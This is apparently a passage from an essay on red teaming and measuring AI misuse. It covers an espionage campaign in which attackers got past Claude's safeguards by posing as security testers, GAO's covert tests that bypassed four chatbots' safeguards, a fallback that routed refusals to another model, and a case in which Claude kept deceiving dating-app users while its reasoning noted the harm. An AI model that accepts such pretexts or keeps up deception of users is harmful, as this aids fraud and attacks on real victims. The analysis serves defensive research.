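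| Foreseen but not prevented | The weakness | Succeeded | The lab fixed one pretext and he used another |
| Missed | Nothing | Succeeded | He rents the model out to other scammers, which nobody tested |
| Feared but not seen | The weakness | Nothing that anyone noticed | Testers got the model to phone a victim, but no scammer seems to have bothered |

Outsiders can't easily tell the first outcome from the last, because neither leaves a victim. The lab might be able to, if the scammer typed something recognisable before he gave up. But if a scammer succeeds and nobody notices, the lab will wrongly conclude from its records that no crime happened.

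### Why prevented misuse is hard to count

The number of requests a lab blocks doesn't measure how many crimes it prevents. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests for romance-scam letters in a month. Novelists and other honest people sent 300 of them, and 20 scammers sent 35 each. If five of the scammers then find a pretext that works, twelve switch to another company's model, and three give up, the 1,000 blocks have stopped three scammers. But the count also leaves out anyone who heard that the model was strict and never opened an account.

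Some users do switch to another company's model when one refuses them. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the platform behind the request, which served dozens of life scientists in places where the company doesn't offer its models. Its developer had set it up so that when Claude refused a request, the request went to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists meant any harm, but if they had, its filter might only have changed which company helped them.

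A safeguard can also reduce harm without preventing it. Another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, got help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In a simple tally, this would count as a failure of the safeguards, even though they kept the most useful models out of the project.

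It is just as hard to tell how much misuse testers prevent by finding weaknesses first. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Nobody knows whether criminals would have found them. A lab could measure prevention properly by switching a safeguard off for a random half of its users, but the experiment would help scammers rob people.

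### Plausible, demonstrated and observed misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions that discussions of misuse often run together: whether a system can do the harmful thing at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether anyone actually uses it that way (observed use).

In the romance scam, the tester's first convincing letter showed that the misuse was plausible. Her repeats, and any trial with volunteers, would show how well the model performs the task. Only a real scammer's account can show that people are using the model this way. Most red-team findings are therefore evidence of plausibility or performance, not of observed use. A lab that reads them as forecasts may spend its time on misuse that doesn't interest criminals, but one that waits for observed use will act only after a victim has lost her savings.

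A company that hosts its model can search user accounts for misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with their copies. Nearly all the evidence below comes from hosted models, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which has published the most detail.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had caught these users, and the researchers kept the accounts with enough detail to classify. They summarised each user's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attack techniques that Microsoft's red team also uses. This produced 13,873 observations.

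The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible impact. They added the three parts, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk use multiplication. If someone got working malware from the model but had no known victims, multiplying by an impact of zero would give a risk of zero, although the lab would certainly want to know about that user. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

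The share of accounts with a medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also found that people with low or middling skills had begun to use the model during live attacks, not just to prepare for them.

This is good evidence that the misuse Anthropic catches has become more serious. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, because the study leaves out everyone who wasn't caught and every banned user whose records were too sparse. The researchers also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their figures are shares of a selected group, and those shares can rise even if the number of attackers falls.

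Investigators have traditionally judged how dangerous an attacker is by his skill, the number of techniques he uses and his choice of tools. None of these predicted the risk score well. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score and the number of techniques 0.27, so each accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Four in five users worked through Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but they were no riskier than the others.

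Users' requests were a better guide. The 54 users who had Claude help them move through a network they had already entered averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 across all users. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because Claude's contribution counts towards the total.

A tester playing a novice still shouldn't use her own expertise, but these results mean she should let the novice ask for work he doesn't understand, since real novices now do. She can therefore try an attack that requires programming even if the novice she is playing can't program.

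### The spies who claimed to be testers

One group in the study, a state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic made public in November 2025, scored the full 100 points. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. It stood out because Claude carried out most of the attack by itself, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Anthropic's original account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, reports that the attackers targeted roughly thirty organizations and got into a few.

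The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive testing. An honest tester might have typed the same thing, and a model can't call the client to check. Suppose 900 testers and 100 criminals ask for the same help, and all of them claim to be testers. The claim doesn't change the 10% chance that any one of them is a criminal. Refusing everyone would mostly hurt honest people, but the model would help all 100 criminals if it believed every claim.

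A record of honest work doesn't prove much either. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into. A lab therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a check on the person's identity and employer. Anthropic now sends some of the riskier security requests through a verification programme for defenders. A spy could set up a front company to pass the check, but that takes more effort than lying in a prompt.

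In the table above, this case counts as foreseen but not prevented. Red teams had expected state hackers, and disguising the purpose of a request is one of the first things testers try. Anthropic caught the operation through its investigations after the hackers had fooled the model, which is a reason to test monitoring as well as refusals.

### A real romance scam, and other cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse, from spying to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presents the most notable cases, not typical ones, so readers can't use it to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

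One real case was much larger than the invented romance scam. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 characters played by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio also used real people, roughly one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and reassure users who had doubts. Users paid to keep sending messages.

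Microsoft's testers had already shown that a language model could help with a scam, and Anthropic had reported a smaller dating-message service in 2025, so the harm was no surprise. But the test session described earlier would have missed this version, because the tester counted a success only when the model asked for money, and here the app did the charging. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed the deception. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including a few in which its reasoning identified the harm.

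The cyberattacks in the report relied mainly on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and systems that nobody had updated, which supports Microsoft's advice to test simple attacks first. Some groups also used Claude to find previously unknown flaws. AI made the attacks faster and cheaper. One activist working alone got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking.

Propaganda was common, but it often had little audience. A French advertising company used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The content with the widest genuine reach came from people who could already broadcast it through a radio station or state broadcaster. Testers can't tell from an article whether anybody will read it, even if they can measure how persuasive it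 is.

Other companies have reported similar patterns. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Finds More Chinese Groups Using ChatGPT for Malicious Purposes* (2025) summarises a June OpenAI report on covert operations and users who wrote and debugged malware. OpenAI said the operations were generally small and aimed at limited audiences. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, from January 2025, found that Gemini helped hackers and propagandists work faster without giving them new abilities. Those who tried to jailbreak it mostly copied publicly posted prompts, and their attempts failed.

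The tone had changed by June 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published industry testimony warning that attackers may have the initiative in the short term, because they can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can respond. But the agreement between companies is weaker evidence than it seems, because each company chooses which cases to publish and some of the same groups use several companies' models.

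Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The stronger safeguards on those models may explain this. But attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or have used the newer ones without getting caught.

### What earlier system cards had tested

Published tests let us check a few predictions. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 is useful because its testers covered many kinds of misuse, and the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet add more on biology.

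| Misuse | Earlier tests | Later misuse of Claude | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists, especially with a human editor | State-media staff used it as a sub-editor | Foreseen but not prevented |
| Cyberattacks | GPT-4 could draft phishing emails but was no better than existing tools at moving through networks | 54 of the 832 banned users had its help with exactly that | Foreseen in part, then out of date |
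| Biological weapons | Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved people's plans, but even the best would have failed | Trained scientists used it for research that could serve medicine or weapons | A novice's attack was feared but not seen |
| Conventional weapons | GPT-4's testers covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | Groups in Yemen, Russia and China developed weapons software | Missed by these tests |

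The comparison is rough because it sets one company's tests beside misuse of another company's models, and because a system card leaves out much of what testers did. The cyber row shows how quickly a correct finding can become outdated, since GPT-4's testers were judging the model they had.

Conventional weapons are the clearest gap. Anthropic's policy already banned weapons development, so the company had foreseen the harm in general terms. But in its September report, Anthropic called weapons developers a new category of misuse. Alongside the report, its Frontier Red Team developed new tests based on what these users had done. By then, the group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

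Anthropic designed its biology filters mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but the users who worried the company in 2026 were professionals with laboratories. Two of them redesigned toxins largely without interference, because the filters weren't meant to cover that research. The same work could also lead to painkillers. Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably detect a scientist's intentions, and that only verified users should get the most advanced biological help.

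### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, posed as a malicious user to secretly test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced attack plans in less than 12 hours each, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The safeguards responded every time, for instance by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

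According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection, and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The article also reports that GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform and didn't disclose which platform produced which result. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked for them.

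Four successes in four tests are enough to show that the problem wasn't a rare accident. If every 12-hour attempt had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 5% of the time, so the true chance was probably higher. This assumes that the four platforms were equally easy to beat. One success in one attempt is very weak evidence about any single platform, and the results can't show which company has the best safeguards.

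The tests also leave the uplift uncertain. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but argued that the platforms were dangerous because they could combine it within hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but its summary doesn't describe a comparison group that did the same job with only a search engine. A lone attacker also couldn't ask a panel of experts whether his plan would work, so he might trust a bad plan or abandon a good one.

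Under the PPOu framework, GAO's results are strong evidence of plausibility and some evidence of performance. Evidence of observed use has to come from elsewhere. ABC News mentions mass shootings in Florida and Canada that, according to the authorities, gunmen planned with the help of AI. Those cases show that violent people use these models, but not whether the models made the shootings more likely or more deadly.

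### Is it security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed research and published exercises and found wide differences in what teams tested, how they tested it, what they disclosed and what happened afterwards. They accept that companies may use red teaming well internally, but they think presenting it in public as an answer to every risk of AI comes close to security theatre, which is protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, so that others can tell what the testing was for and whether it changed anything.

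GAO's results support the critics. The four companies behind these platforms are among the richest developers in the world. Outsiders still got past their safeguards with techniques that were already common, in no more hours than an attacker could spend over a weekend.

But some red-team results have changed what labs did, so those exercises weren't just theatre. OpenAI strengthened DALL-E 2's defences after testers got past them, and Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. GAO's tests also can't show how easy the platforms would have been to beat without red teaming.

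The labs don't promise that red teaming finds everything. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* concedes that red teaming captures risks only at one point in time. About 18 months before the covert tests, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that developers recognised their models may remain open to attack despite continuous monitoring. This is honest, but it makes the labs' claims hard to test, because a company that expects some attacks to succeed can treat any successful attack as one it expected.

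A lab could answer the charge by making a prediction that a test could prove wrong. For example, it might predict that testers with 12 hours and only published jailbreaks will fail to get a workable attack plan in at least nine out of ten sessions. GAO or another outside organization could run the sessions. The lab would need to repeat the test after each major change, because published jailbreaks keep improving.

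### Testing the model but not what surrounds it

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming began as a way to question an organisation's plans and assumptions, and that AI labs have narrowed it to a search for flaws in models. That leaves out harm that arises from how models, users and institutions affect one another. The paper recommends testing at two levels. At the micro level, a team attacks the model. At the macro level, testers from several professions examine the whole life of the system, from the reasons for building it to how people use it after release.

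Labs already do some of this. Microsoft's model of an attack includes the software around the language model, and its testers found new risks in Bing Chat after they had already tested GPT-4 on its own. Anthropic's investigators look for patterns across many accounts, and the company now argues that filters must work alongside identity checks and stored records.

Misuse in 2026 still gives the critics a good deal of support. A consultant who was probably working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant didn't shut it down. Other attackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their requests looked like the customers' own. Red teamers who type harmful requests into an ordinary account would find neither problem.

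The dating apps suggest a way to test how long such misuse goes unnoticed. A red team could build a small dating app, recruit volunteers who have agreed to some deception, and let the model play most of the characters for two weeks. The team wouldn't tell the lab's fraud investigators which account was running the app, and it would record how many days passed before somebody noticed.
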